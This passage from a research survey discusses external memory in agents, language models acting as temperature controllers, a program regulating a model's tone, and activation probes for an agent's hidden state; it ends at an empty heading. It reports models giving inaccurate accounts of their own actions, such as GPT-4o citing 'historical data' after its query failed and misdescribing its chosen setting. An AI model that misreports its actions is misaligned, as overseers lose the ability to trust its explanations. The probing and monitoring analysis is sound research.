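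The definition requires only that the artifact imply that the earlier observation occurred at some point, but the proof also assumes that the artifact determines when. For example, a folded page might imply only that Alice saw an unfolded one at some earlier step. If she deletes the entry for step 2, and the entry for step 3 also reads "unfolded page", she can no longer tell what she saw at step 2.

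The definition is also too strict to cover much of what a control loop stores. In the heated box, a log entry of 25 °C is an artifact of that reading only if nothing else could have produced the entry. If other people or programs can write to the log, the entry doesn't qualify. The running total in the notes file is not an artifact of any one reading, because many series of errors add up to 10. Martin and colleagues leave uncertain traces, and traces of several observations at once, to later work.

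### The grid and the test

Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalises memory if it would need more internal capacity to do as well without the artifacts. They measure capacity by the agent's number of learnable parameters. They compared a smaller agent that could see a trace with a larger agent of the same design that could not. If the smaller agent earned at least as much reward, they took the difference in parameters as an upper limit on the memory it had externalised.

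The grid has 13 by 13 cells. Each cell displays its own fixed pattern of 8 by 8 pixels, about a tenth of them black, and the agent sees a picture of the nine cells around its position. The picture does not show walls or the goal. The agent moves one cell at a time in four directions. Its only reward is 1 point each time it reaches the goal, after which it returns to the start.

The simpler of the two designs is linear Q-learning. For each action a, the agent has a list of weights w(a), one for each pixel it can see. It estimates the future reward from that action by multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results:

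q(o, a) = w(a)·o

It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. After each step, it corrects the weights for the action it took:

w(a) ← w(a) + α·[r + γ·max q(o′, a′) − q(o, a)]·o

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the new observation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, α sets the size of the correction and γ = 0.95 discounts later rewards. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate and its previous one. The agents had 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action. Each weight applied to one pixel, so agents with fewer weights also saw less of the picture. An agent with 16 weights saw a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the middle of its cell, while one with 576 saw the whole picture.

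The other design, the deep Q-network (DQN), replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. All the DQN agents saw the whole picture, and their networks had two or three layers, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 units per hidden layer. Martin and colleagues chose α in separate runs, then ran each agent 30 times in each setting, starting from different random parameters. They counted a case as externalisation only if the smaller agent did significantly better than the larger one at the 5 per cent level.

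### What the agents gained from a visible trace

In the first experiment, a line on the grid showed the shortest path from the start to the goal. The second used four other kinds of marking: a suboptimal path eight steps longer than necessary, a misleading path that headed towards the goal and then veered off, a path that followed a random walk, and landmarks, such as circles and squares, scattered over the grid. In the third, the agent drew the path as it moved.

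This table gives the average number of times the linear agents reached the goal:

| Visible marking | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Suboptimal path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
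| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent that had 16 weights per action and could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. By the paper's measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. The small agent did about as well as the 400-weight agent without a path.

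The size of this effect is easy to understand. With a tenth of the pixels black, nearly a fifth of all 4 by 4 patches are blank, so an agent with 16 weights cannot tell many of the cells apart. The line is three pixels wide, so it shows up even in a patch that small. A linear agent needs at least 169 weights to give each of the 169 cells an arbitrary value, but only a few to follow a rule such as "go right where the line is horizontal".

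The evidence from the neural networks is weaker. Martin and colleagues point to the three-layer networks, where those with 16 units per layer and the shortest path scored 4,313, and those with 32 units per layer and no path scored 4,179. Judging by the reported standard errors, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Among the other markings, linear agents passed the test in three cases with the suboptimal path, two each with the misleading and random paths, and one with the landmarks. The DQN agents passed in two cases each with the suboptimal path and the landmarks, one with the random path, and none with the misleading path. All eight networks still scored higher on average with the misleading path than without any path, so the count of zero doesn't mean that the path had no effect. The two-layer network with 32 units even scored 4,470 with the misleading path, while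 the larger three-layer network scored 4,179 without a path, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. The clearest failures were the smallest linear agents, with 16 weights, which gained nothing from a random path and almost nothing from landmarks.

An agent can't reach the goal just by following a random path, and landmarks don't lead anywhere, so path-following does not explain all of the gains. Part of the explanation is probably that markings of any kind make the cells easier to tell apart.

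In the third experiment, each move left a faint line behind the agent, which faded as the grid erased pixels at random. Martin and colleagues used only linear agents here, because DQN relearns from a large store of old experiences and couldn't handle a picture that kept changing. An agent with 256 weights and a trail outperformed one with 400 weights and no trail, which passes the test, but the 400-weight agent also did worse than the 256-weight agent when neither had a trail. The 256-weight agent with a trail reached the goal 757 more times than the same-sized agent without one, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The trail raised the average at all five sizes. This is the only experiment in which the trace recorded the agent's own past, but the evidence for externalisation is much weaker than with the shortest path.

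### Saved weights and stored state

None of these agents has to remember anything during a run. Each cell has its own pattern and the goal stays in place, so the best move depends only on the current cell. The agents also have no internal state that carries over between steps, apart from their slowly changing weights. The visible path reduces the number of weights an agent needs for a good policy. Martin and colleagues similarly describe the result as episodic memory (of particular past events) reducing the need for procedural memory (of how to do something).

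The experiments also fit the theorem only loosely. The experimenters drew the fixed paths in advance, so a line on the floor guides the agent but doesn't record where it has been. Strictly by the definition, the grid without a path also contains artifacts. Every run begins in the same cell, so observing any other recognisable cell guarantees that the agent has already seen the starting cell. The comparison therefore measures the value of a visible marking, not of artifacts in general.

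*Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes an older experiment that is closer to what regulation needs. A simulated cart had to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The stops in between looked identical, and the cart couldn't sense whether it was carrying a load, so the correct direction depended on which end it had visited last. The agent had one external bit, which it could set or clear by an action and which appeared in every observation. The solution was to set the bit at the unloading point and drive right, then clear it at the loading point and drive left. The policy was a table from observations to actions, with no memory. On a track with five stops, the agent learned the shortest possible trip in most runs. The information about the load was in the bit, and the policy contained only the rule for using it.

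Neural networks can also use their surroundings as memory. In *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route*, Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues compare two familiar ways of giving a network memory, connections that loop back and delayed copies of its inputs, with a third, in which the network drops markers in its surroundings and detects them later. The third needs only a feed-forward network, which computes each output from the current input alone. *Meaning Versus Information, Prediction Versus Memory, and Question Versus Answer* (2021) reports that networks of this kind can do tasks that require memory. A language-model agent is in much the same position when its earlier readings are no longer in its context but are still in its notes file.

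When the surroundings offer no such help, an agent may have to build the record internally. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes simulated agents that cannot see but have an internal memory that carries over between steps. They reach their goal in new environments about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers transplanted the memory of an agent that had finished its journey into a second blind agent, and concluded from their experiments that the memory contained an implicit map of the surroundings, which researchers could look for with a probe.

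### Consequences for probing

An agent trained with a trace in view may never learn to store what the trace records, because training rewards it for acting well and storing a copy of something already visible doesn't improve its actions. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) reports a related effect in networks with an internal memory. As training went on, their hidden states shared more information with beliefs about the variables that mattered for control, and less with beliefs about those that didn't. A variable that matters but is always visible is a different case, and it is only a guess that an agent would also not learn to store it.

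A probe may still detect the variable while the trace is visible. *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* compares simulated agents with the same task but different sensors. When the sensors supplied the agent's position, a key neuron responded to location and orientation. A probe on that neuron could recover the location, but this wouldn't show that the agent remembered where it was.

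Martin and colleagues did not probe their agents. Their linear agents have almost nothing to probe, since they map pixels directly to four action values. The DQN agents have hidden layers, so one could train one network with the path and another without it, probe both for the distance to the goal, and then erase the path. If the first network relied on the path, erasing it should make both the probe and the navigation less accurate. For the box, one could compare a model trained with the running total of errors always in its context to a model trained to work out the total from past readings.

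It's uncertain how far these results carry over to language models. The largest DQN here had 32 units per hidden layer, while language models have billions of parameters and learn arithmetic from general text. A language model could probably add up a list of errors even if its later training had always supplied the total. Parameter count is also a poor guide to what a model stores between actions, and in the linear agents, changing the count also changes the field of view. The experiments also don't test whether an agent can hold a variable steady against disturbances, because the task is navigation and each run ends when the agent reaches the goal.

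### The extended mind and the criteria for memory

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers argue that an outside record can be part of an agent's mind. They compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They think the only difference is that Otto's information is stored outside his skin, and that treating this as decisive would beg the question.

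One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga could lose her memory, and that reliable access is enough in both cases. A critic might also say that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does. The step may be needless in everyday explanations, but it is useful to someone deciding where to place a probe, because it separates the habit of consulting the notebook, which is in Otto's head, from the address, which is in the notebook.

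Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary. A notes file that the scaffold pastes into every prompt has the first two features. Whether the model trusts the file would need to be tested, and an entry that someone else secretly added lacks the fourth feature.

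Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, objects that human memory fails most of these criteria. People store things they don't believe, forget much of what they store, and reject some of what they recall. He considers weaker criteria that Otto's notebook would still meet, but finds them inadequate too. In his view, biological memory reconstructs the past, while a notebook is designed to preserve information, so external memory resembles biological memory but is a different kind of thing.

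Martin and colleagues draw on Michaelian's discussion but reach the opposite conclusion. They take three criteria from *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* (Sims and Kiverstein, 2021), a paper about a brainless organism that navigates by the slime trails it leaves behind. A memory should improve decisions, it should be able to change, and some process should select what is relevant. The paths in the grid increase reward, and learning gradually selects what the agent uses, but only the agent's own trail changes as it moves. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed paths are read-only and suggest that the criteria may need refining, because agents benefit from these paths anyway.

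For monitoring, whether the notebook's contents change what the agent does matters more than whether the notebook counts as memory. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there. Until the two men open their notebooks, no examination of their brains could reveal which street each will choose. Similarly, if two copies of the box agent have different targets in their notes files, examining the models could not reveal which target each will pursue until the scaffold shows each model its file.

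## Closed-loop experiments with language models as controllers and as controlled systems

The agents on the grid had a goal to reach but no variable to hold steady. Several researchers have used language models to hold a variable steady, usually a temperature, and one developer has built a program that tries to regulate the language model itself. None of them recorded activations, but their experiments show what a model receives at each step, and therefore how much of a control problem it can solve without remembering anything.

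### Five models and a heated box

In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to control the temperature of a 50 by 50 by 60 cm box using its heater and its fans, which exchange air with the room. Once a minute for about six hours, the software gave the model the current temperature, the outside temperature and a set point that changed over time. The model returned a heater setting from 0 to 1, a command to turn the fans on or off, and a short explanation.

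A heat-balance equation describes the box:

dT/dt = H/(ρ·V·Cp) − F·(T − T_amb)/V

Here T is the temperature inside, T_amb the temperature outside, H the heater's power, V the volume of the box, F the airflow through the fans, and ρ and Cp the density and specific heat of air. The first term is the warming from the heater, and the second is the cooling from the fans, which grows with the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. The equation leaves out heat loss through the walls, so the temperature never changes when the heater and fans are off.

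Calculating the heater's effect from its rated power gives far too high a figure. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) describes what seems to be the same box with a 100-watt heater, which by the equation would warm the air by about 0.5 °C per second. Østensen and colleagues instead estimated the heater's effect from measurements, and their printed forecasts imply that a minute at full power adds only about 0.26 °C. This is the gain b of the loop equation, more than a hundred times smaller than the rated power suggests.

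The models' standing instructions define the error as the temperature minus the set point, state whether the heater and the fans raise or lower the temperature, and ask for smaller control values when the error is small. This is roughly the proportional rule, so the models did not have to work out a control rule. In two further conditions, the prompt made it the first priority to use the heater, or the fans, as little as possible. The table gives the average distance between the temperature and the set point where the paper's text reports it.

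| Model (parameters) | No penalty | Penalty on heater use | Penalty on fan use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (1 billion) | Above 1 °C, usually several degrees too cold | Better, but still poor | Fails to stay close |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion) | Above 1 °C, usually several degrees too cold | Fails to follow the set point | Better, relying mostly on the heater |
| Mistral (7 billion) | Below 1 °C, but 15 to 20 minutes late | 6.536 °C, too cold | Poor, with the temperature drifting upwards |
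| Qwen-3 (14 billion) | 0.086 °C | 0.098 °C | 0.104 °C |
| GPT-4o (undisclosed) | Below 1 °C | Below 0.2 °C | Much worse than without the penalty |

Qwen-3 did better than GPT-4o, which is probably much larger, so size alone does not explain the results. Mistral identified the need to save heat but then ran the fans, which cooled the box further.

It is not entirely clear whether the models heated a real box in these runs. The paper describes physical equipment and measurements taken from it, but its description of the software says that the language model receives values from "the simulated model", and the outside temperature is exactly 20 °C throughout the tables that compare the models' decisions. In either case, the set point was the main thing that changed during a run. Østensen and colleagues leave environmental disturbances and sensor noise to future work. Their experiment shows that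 some language models can follow a moving target, which is easier to demonstrate than regulation against disturbances such as draughts or an open lid.

The models' explanations contain a clue about where the accumulated error might be. With the temperature 0.02 °C from its set point, GPT-4o lowered the heater from 0.70 to 0.50, whereas a purely proportional controller would switch it off at zero error. In another run Qwen-3, about 0.2 °C too cold, raised the heater from 0.5 to 0.6. A controller that adjusts its last setting behaves like the agent that turns a knob in steps, because the setting accumulates past corrections. The paper lists only the two temperatures and the set point as inputs at each step, but the models must also have received the previous setting, probably in earlier messages. If so, the last command in the context already held the accumulated correction, and the models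 did not have to add up any errors.

Four of the five models have published weights, so someone could repeat the experiment and record activations. However, the prompt includes the temperature and the set point every minute, so a text baseline could copy them. Qwen-3 also kept the error so small that a probe for the error would have little variation to learn from.

### The prediction tool and the explanations

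Østensen and colleagues gave Qwen-3 and GPT-4o a simulator based on the heat-balance equation. Before acting, a model could submit a ten-minute plan and receive the predicted temperatures and the final error. In one example, the box started at 25.79 °C, and Qwen-3 tested a plan that raised the heater step by step from 0.60 to 1.00, with the fans on for three of the ten minutes. The simulator predicted that the box would end 0.41 °C too warm.

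With the simulator, Qwen-3 kept the temperature smoother, used less heat and ran the fans intermittently instead of for long periods. The paper gives no average errors for this comparison. It reports that the model often overshot without the simulator, which is odd given its average error of 0.086 °C in the main experiment. The likely reason is that the comparison required ten-minute plans, while in the main runs the model chose one minute at a time. The simulator may therefore have compensated for a harder task. It is a very explicit internal model of the box, but it is in the scaffold's code.

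The models' written explanations are an unreliable record of the variables. When every model was shown a box at exactly its set point of 25 °C, Gemma-3 wrote that the temperature was above the set point and that the heater had to come on to lower it, then left the heater off and turned on the fans.

Even Qwen-3's explanations contain wrong numbers. In the run with a heater penalty, the model gave the temperature as 26.0 °C, 0.4 °C below the set point, and then gave the error as −0.2 °C. The paper lists a temperature of 26.61 °C and a set point of 26.83 °C, so only the −0.2 °C figure was right. The command, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12, suits this smaller error. The paper may contain a copying mistake, because the same opening sentence appears in Qwen-3's explanation from another run, where the temperature was 25.97 °C and the sentence was correct.

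In another case, the model was probably right and the paper's table misleading. Qwen-3 gave the set point as 25.9 °C, while the table lists 26.74 °C. The simulator's forecasts from about the same moment imply a set point of 25.89 °C one minute ahead and 26.74 °C ten minutes ahead, so the table seems to list the value at the end of the plan. Anyone who trains a probe on such data needs sensor readings and set points with exact times, because neither the model's explanations nor a summary table is a reliable source of labels.

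### A greenhouse and an office building

Rasheed and colleagues had GPT-4o control a real greenhouse with a live plant. At each decision, GPT-4o received the target, the current temperature and the outside temperature, and was asked for heater and fan settings. One version of the controller had only this information. Another could also query a database of earlier experiments, and others could test candidate settings on a predictive model.

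The version without tools followed the target reasonably well. According to a chart of average errors, the versions with the database and with a neural-network predictor were the most accurate, but the plain version with a penalty on fan use was nearly as accurate. Versions with other predictors were less accurate. Moving more information into the scaffold changed the style of control but did not reliably reduce the error.

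GPT-4o did not always use the information available to it. In one case its query for past temperatures failed, but it still set the heater to 0.75 and turned the fan on, citing "historical data" in its explanation. Rasheed and colleagues could spot this because they logged the queries next to the explanation. In another case the target was 30 °C, and the predictor gave 30.08 °C for full heat and 28.93 °C for a setting of 0.8. GPT-4o chose 0.8 to avoid an overshoot, but the summary of its evidence describes that setting as the one closest to 30.

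The two papers also print different answers to a query about the same six hours of records. The sample in the 2025 paper shows heater settings from 0.42 to 1.00 with the fan off. In the 2026 paper, the model reported that the heater had been off and the fan on throughout. Unless the database had changed, at least one of these answers is wrong, and the model had the wrong answer in its context when it made its decision.

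*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI model to control a simulated office building with five zones. The model was supposed to manage comfort and energy use, and its output every 15 minutes was a heating and a cooling set point for each zone. The simulated heating and cooling equipment then worked towards those set points, so the fast loop that responds to sunshine and cold air ran outside the language model.

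Its prompt is much more detailed than those of the other studies. It contains the current state of every zone, a description of how zones, sensors and equipment connect, and the previous ten steps with the actions taken. The model writes a plan for the next 75 minutes, but the software applies only the first 15 minutes and then prompts the model for a new plan. If a plan breaks the limits or has the wrong format, the software uses a fixed rule instead, which happened in fewer than 0.1 per cent of steps.

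| Item | Heated box | Greenhouse without tools | ThermoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | Temperature, every minute | Temperature, at every decision | Temperature, humidity and occupancy of each zone |
| Target | Set point, every minute | Target temperature, at every decision | General goals for comfort and energy |
| Earlier steps | The previous heater setting, judging by the explanations | None in the published prompt | The last ten steps, or 150 minutes |
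| Left for the model to retain | Earlier errors, unless old messages stay in the conversation | Previous settings and earlier errors | Anything older than 150 minutes |

The network keeps nothing between calls, so the model lacks whatever is in the last row, except for what the room's present state reflects. None of the three tasks obviously requires that information, since the proportional rule needs only the current temperature and the target.

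Bhatt and colleagues compared ThermoLLM with four other controllers for a week in each of six combinations of city and season. ThermoLLM ranked first in all six on a score that weights energy use and comfort equally. Its energy use varied little across five repeated weeks, with a mean of 304.80 kWh and a standard deviation of 0.27 kWh. But they did not test it without the ten-step history, so we can't tell how much it relied on that history.

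ThermoLLM's comfort figures also allow a rough check on regulation. They use the predicted mean vote, an estimate of how warm or cold people would feel, with 0 as neutral and −0.5 to 0.5 as acceptable. One comparison controller keeps the thermostats at a fixed seasonal setting, which shows what happens without the language model's adjustments. In Chicago in January, the predicted mean vote was outside the acceptable range in 62 per cent of occupied samples with the fixed setting and 5 per cent with ThermoLLM. The standard deviation was almost the same, at 0.362 with the fixed setting and 0.365 with ThermoLLM, but the average rose from −0.479, near the cold edge of the range, to −0.259. A better fixed setting might have achieved much of this improvement.

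In all three June scenarios, the fixed setting kept people comfortable slightly more often than ThermoLLM did, but it used more energy. ThermoLLM may still be regulating comfort, since a controller that tries to save energy should let comfort drift within the acceptable range. But the figures don't measure how much of the weather's effect the model cancelled.

### A program that regulates the model

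*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) reverses the roles. The language model is the controlled system, like the box, and an ordinary program is the controller, which tries to keep the model's replies calm when a user is hostile.

At each turn a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rates the user's message for intensity, I, from 0 to 1, and valence, v, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. The program receives these numbers and a measure of repetition, but no text. It keeps a running value called arousal, which it updates by

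P = I·max(0, −v)

arousal ← clip(arousal + g·P − d)

where g and d are constants and "clip" keeps the result within its permitted range. Sharma has not published the constants. With g = 0.5 and d = 0.1, say, four messages with an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.75 would raise arousal from 0 to 0.8. Each friendly message after that would lower it by 0.1.

The program then picks an instruction for the language model. If arousal is high or a single message is hostile enough, the instruction is to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility, and the program reduces the randomness of the model's output. When the user becomes friendly again, the instruction is to start afresh without defensiveness.

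The program stores arousal, and the language model sees only the resulting instruction. Because many arousal values lead to the same instruction, a probe on the language model could recover the instruction but not the exact value, except as far as it can be inferred from the conversation.

Sharma tested four models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, each with and without the control layer. The models responded to 17 single messages, three times each, and went through five scripted ten-turn conversations. All four models then rated every reply for reactivity on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 16 combinations of model and judge. The controlled version was calmer in 15 of them, and significantly so in 13. Sharma had set improvement in all 16 as the criterion in advance, and reports that the system missed it. Reactivity fell by an average of 1.48 points for Gemini, 0.61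 for Opus, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm.

These results don't show that the feedback mechanism caused the improvement. The controlled version also had a calm default instruction, a document describing its values, a memory of earlier episodes and usually less randomness, while the comparison version had a plain assistant prompt. Sharma has not yet tested a fixed instruction to stay calm, and calls this the most important next experiment. One development run suggests that such an instruction could do well. A fault in the test software kept valence from reaching the program, so P was always zero and the program never used the instruction for hostile messages, but the run still met its criteria. Sharma attributes this to the default instruction, the description of values and the lower randomness. The run used development models and is not part of the main results.

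Sharma's main evidence for a closed loop is that arousal rises during an attack and falls after an apology, for example from 0.345 to 0.207 over the last three turns with Gemini. But the formula guarantees such a fall whenever the scripted messages turn friendly. It would happen even if nobody showed the messages to the language model. (Arousal did differ slightly between the four models, apparently because Haiku saw something of each conversation.)

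Gubernaut measures the provocation but not the reactivity of the replies. By Modell and colleagues' definition, a system without a sensor for a variable does not regulate it, so Gubernaut does not regulate reactivity. Like the nerves in the cow's skin, it responds to the disturbance itself. With real users, a calm reply might lead to a calmer next message, which would close the loop through the user. This could not happen in the experiment because the user messages were scripted.

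The evaluation is in some ways more credible than most self-assessments, because Sharma fixed the criteria in advance, described several failures, and published the replies and ratings so others can rescore them. However, Sharma is the project's founder and only author, and all the judges were language models. The prompts, rating instructions and test messages also remain private, so nobody else can repeat the experiment. The evidence supports the claim that the complete package made three of the four models calmer on these tests, but it only weakly supports the claim that the arousal variable contributed much to that effect.

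### The test for the controlled variable

The test for the controlled variable is a direct way to find out whether a system regulates something. It comes from perceptual control theory, a school of psychology founded by the engineer William Powers, which holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) argues for the theory as a new foundation for psychology, while acknowledging that it has met significant objections. The test can be used without accepting that larger claim.

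The experimenter picks a variable that the system might be controlling, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, and some action of the system cancels the disturbance, the system is probably controlling the variable. To confirm this, the experimenter stops the system from sensing the variable or acting on it, and checks that control fails.

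Marken's online demonstration *Nature of Control* (2014) lets anyone try the first part. The user moves a mouse to keep a cursor under a target while the computer applies a disturbance to the cursor. When the user does well, the mouse's movements usually have a correlation of between −0.2 and 0.2 with those of the cursor, which is the only thing the user can see responding. Their correlation with the disturbance, which the user can't see, is usually stronger than −0.99. Powers used the same pattern in a 1978 joystick experiment. Mansell and Carey report that a computer in that experiment inferred what each person was trying to control.

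Someone who looked for a correlation between an agent's thermometer readings and its heater settings could find almost none, and wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the thermometer. Hershberger (1998) makes a related point about the heating in his own home in *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori*. The room stays near 72 °F, and the size of the disturbance shows up afterwards in the system's output.

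The demonstration also calculates a measure called stability, which is the variation expected without control divided by the variation observed. A value of 1 means no control, and a much larger value means good control. The measure works even if the experimenter doesn't know the set point. If the user decides to hold the cursor an inch to the right of the target, stability remains high even though the average error is large.

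People are poor at recognising control by watching it. Mansell, Curtis and Zink (2019), in *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception*, tested 164 participants in pairs. One member of each pair used a mouse to keep a dot in the centre of a circle. The researchers designed the disturbance so that cancelling it required mouse movements that wrote "hello" on the screen. Most observers thought the instruction had been to write "hello". The people holding the mouse reported keeping the dot in the circle, and did not know they had written anything.

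Willett, Marken and colleagues had found much the same in *Control blindness* (2017), which reports three experiments in which a person controlled the position of a knot between two rubber bands. Most participants misjudged what the person was trying to do. According to the University of Manchester's *Study reveals how little we know about each other’s intentions*, many still did after the researchers drew their attention to the knot.

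A person reading an agent's transcript is in the same position as the observers. If the heater commands are high at night and low at noon, the agent could be following a daily schedule. It could equally be comparing only the latest reading with 26, which would make it heat more when the weather is colder.

### Testing the heated box

We can work out the expected test result for the box using the proportional agent from the first section, with k = 1, b = 0.5 and a set point of 26 °C.

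1. Choose the air temperature as the suspected variable. As a disturbance, leave the lid ajar for ten minutes, which costs one degree per minute, then close it and shine a lamp on the box for ten minutes, which adds one degree per minute. Repeat this cycle.
2. Find out what the disturbance does on its own by fixing the heater at its normal setting. In the simple equation, the temperature falls from 26 to 16 °C and climbs back again in every cycle.
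3. Let the agent control the heater. The temperature now stays between about 24 and 28 °C. Calculated with variances, stability is about 2.9, so the agent has some control, though not very good control.
4. Compare the commands with the disturbance. The agent settles at two extra units of heat while the lid is ajar and two fewer while the lamp is on, which cancels the disturbance.
5. Block the observation by replacing every reading with 26.0 °C. The agent sees no error and leaves the heater alone, and the temperature again swings by ten degrees.
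6. Restore the readings and disconnect the heater. The commands now respond to the temperature, but the swings remain.
7. Test a rival variable. Make the thermometer read two degrees too high and leave the box otherwise undisturbed. The agent keeps the reading at its target and lets the air cool, so it controls the reading.

The last step matters because many variables usually move together. If the experimenter only opened lids and switched on lamps, tests of the reading and of the air temperature would give the same result. Telling two candidates apart requires a disturbance that affects only one of them.

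A language model could complicate step 5. It might notice that the reading has not changed for half an hour and suspect a broken sensor, or use the outside temperature to guess what is happening. Adding small random variations around 26 would make the false readings more convincing.

None of the studies above ran the full test. Østensen and colleagues varied the set point. Bhatt and colleagues used realistic disturbances but did not block the model's observations. Sharma came closest, partly by accident. The hostile messages were the disturbance, the comparison version showed what happened without the control layer, and the missing valence prevented the program from detecting the provocation. The replies in that run still met the criteria, whereas the test would require control to fail when observation is blocked.

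Passing the test doesn't show where an agent holds its state. The box gives identical results in steps 1 to 7 whether the target is in the prompt, in a notes file or in a constant in the scaffold's code, so the test can't identify which carrier from the first section's table the agent uses. An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by inserting false readings only into the model's context, while the scaffold's own routines keep receiving the true ones. If control then fails, the loop runs through the language model. In the version of the box where the model only calls a function by name, false readings in the context would not affect the temperature.

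## What activation probes have recovered from language-model agents

No published study appears to have probed a network for a regulated variable, a set point or an error while the network was holding that variable steady. Homeostatic reinforcement-learning agents would be natural candidates, because regulation is what they learn to do. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for example, uses the reward

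r(t+1) = β·(D(t) − D(t+1))

where β is a constant and D measures how far the agent's internal state is from its set point. The agent earns reward by bringing that state closer to the set point. But its network also receives the internal state as an observation, and *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) assumes outright that the agent knows its deviation from each set point. A probe that found the error in such an agent might only be recovering an input.

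*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) combines activations with an error signal in a live loop, but the activations are what the controller adjusts. At each step, the controller subtracts the current value of some property of a robot's behaviour, such as height, from a target and uses the difference to set the strength of selected neurons, which have the role of the heater in the box.

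### Steering a hidden automaton

The closest experiment to a probed control loop is a game with random disturbances. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which have an internal memory, to steer a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. At each step, either the agent chooses the symbol or the environment draws it at random, with equal probability. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and earns 1 point if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the simplest task, parity, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent wins if the total number of 1s is even.

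The random symbols are disturbances that the agent has to counteract. This still isn't regulation, because only the final state counts and the agent can let the state vary until then.

Allchin could compute the best possible play exactly. Let V(q, r) be the chance of winning from state q with r symbols to go, δ(q, a) the state that symbol a leads to, and p the chance that the agent controls a step. Then V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for others, and

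V(q, r) = p·max V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p)·mean V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

where the maximum and the mean are over the possible symbols. In parity with p = ½, only the last symbol matters. An agent that has kept count wins whenever it controls that symbol and half of the time otherwise, which makes 75 per cent. Random play wins 50 per cent, or 0.67 of the best possible.

Allchin then used a linear probe to read the true state from the network's features, and measured how far its accuracy exceeded a baseline of always naming the most common state. After training with a weak method, the parity agents received 0.66 of the best possible reward, and the probe beat the baseline by only 1 percentage point. A stronger method raised these figures to 0.79 and 13 points. On a counter with three states, the stronger method produced figures of 0.96 and 34 points. Training the same type of network directly to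 name the state would have allowed gains over the baseline of about 46 points on parity and 60 on the counter.

An agent's network sometimes held the state even though the agent played badly. In a task that required the symbols to end with 1000, the probe gained 62 points, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best possible reward. In a similar task, Allchin pushed the activations along the direction that the probe had found for the state. This produced the predicted change of action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for a random push of the same size. Some of the networks therefore used the decoded state, while others apparently did not.

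The probe failed about twice as often on permutation automata as on others. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same state, so the machine's earlier states can always be worked out from its current state and the symbols it has read. Allchin generated 153 new automata and counted a failure when the probe recovered less than half of the available accuracy. It failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others.

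The accumulated error in the heated box behaves like a permutation automaton, because a given error shifts every possible total by the same amount, so two different totals never merge. If Allchin's result applies here, a trained network is less likely to hold the running total internally than any other part of a regulator's state. However, these agents learned from a single reward at the end of each game, whereas a heater controller can get feedback every minute.

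Allchin also tried the task on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. On counters with at least three states, the probe recovered 48 to 62 per cent of the available accuracy after 8 symbols and 13 to 25 per cent after 24. Allchin presents this only as a feasibility check, but the decline with length suggests that probes may work less well on long runs.

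### The login-session test

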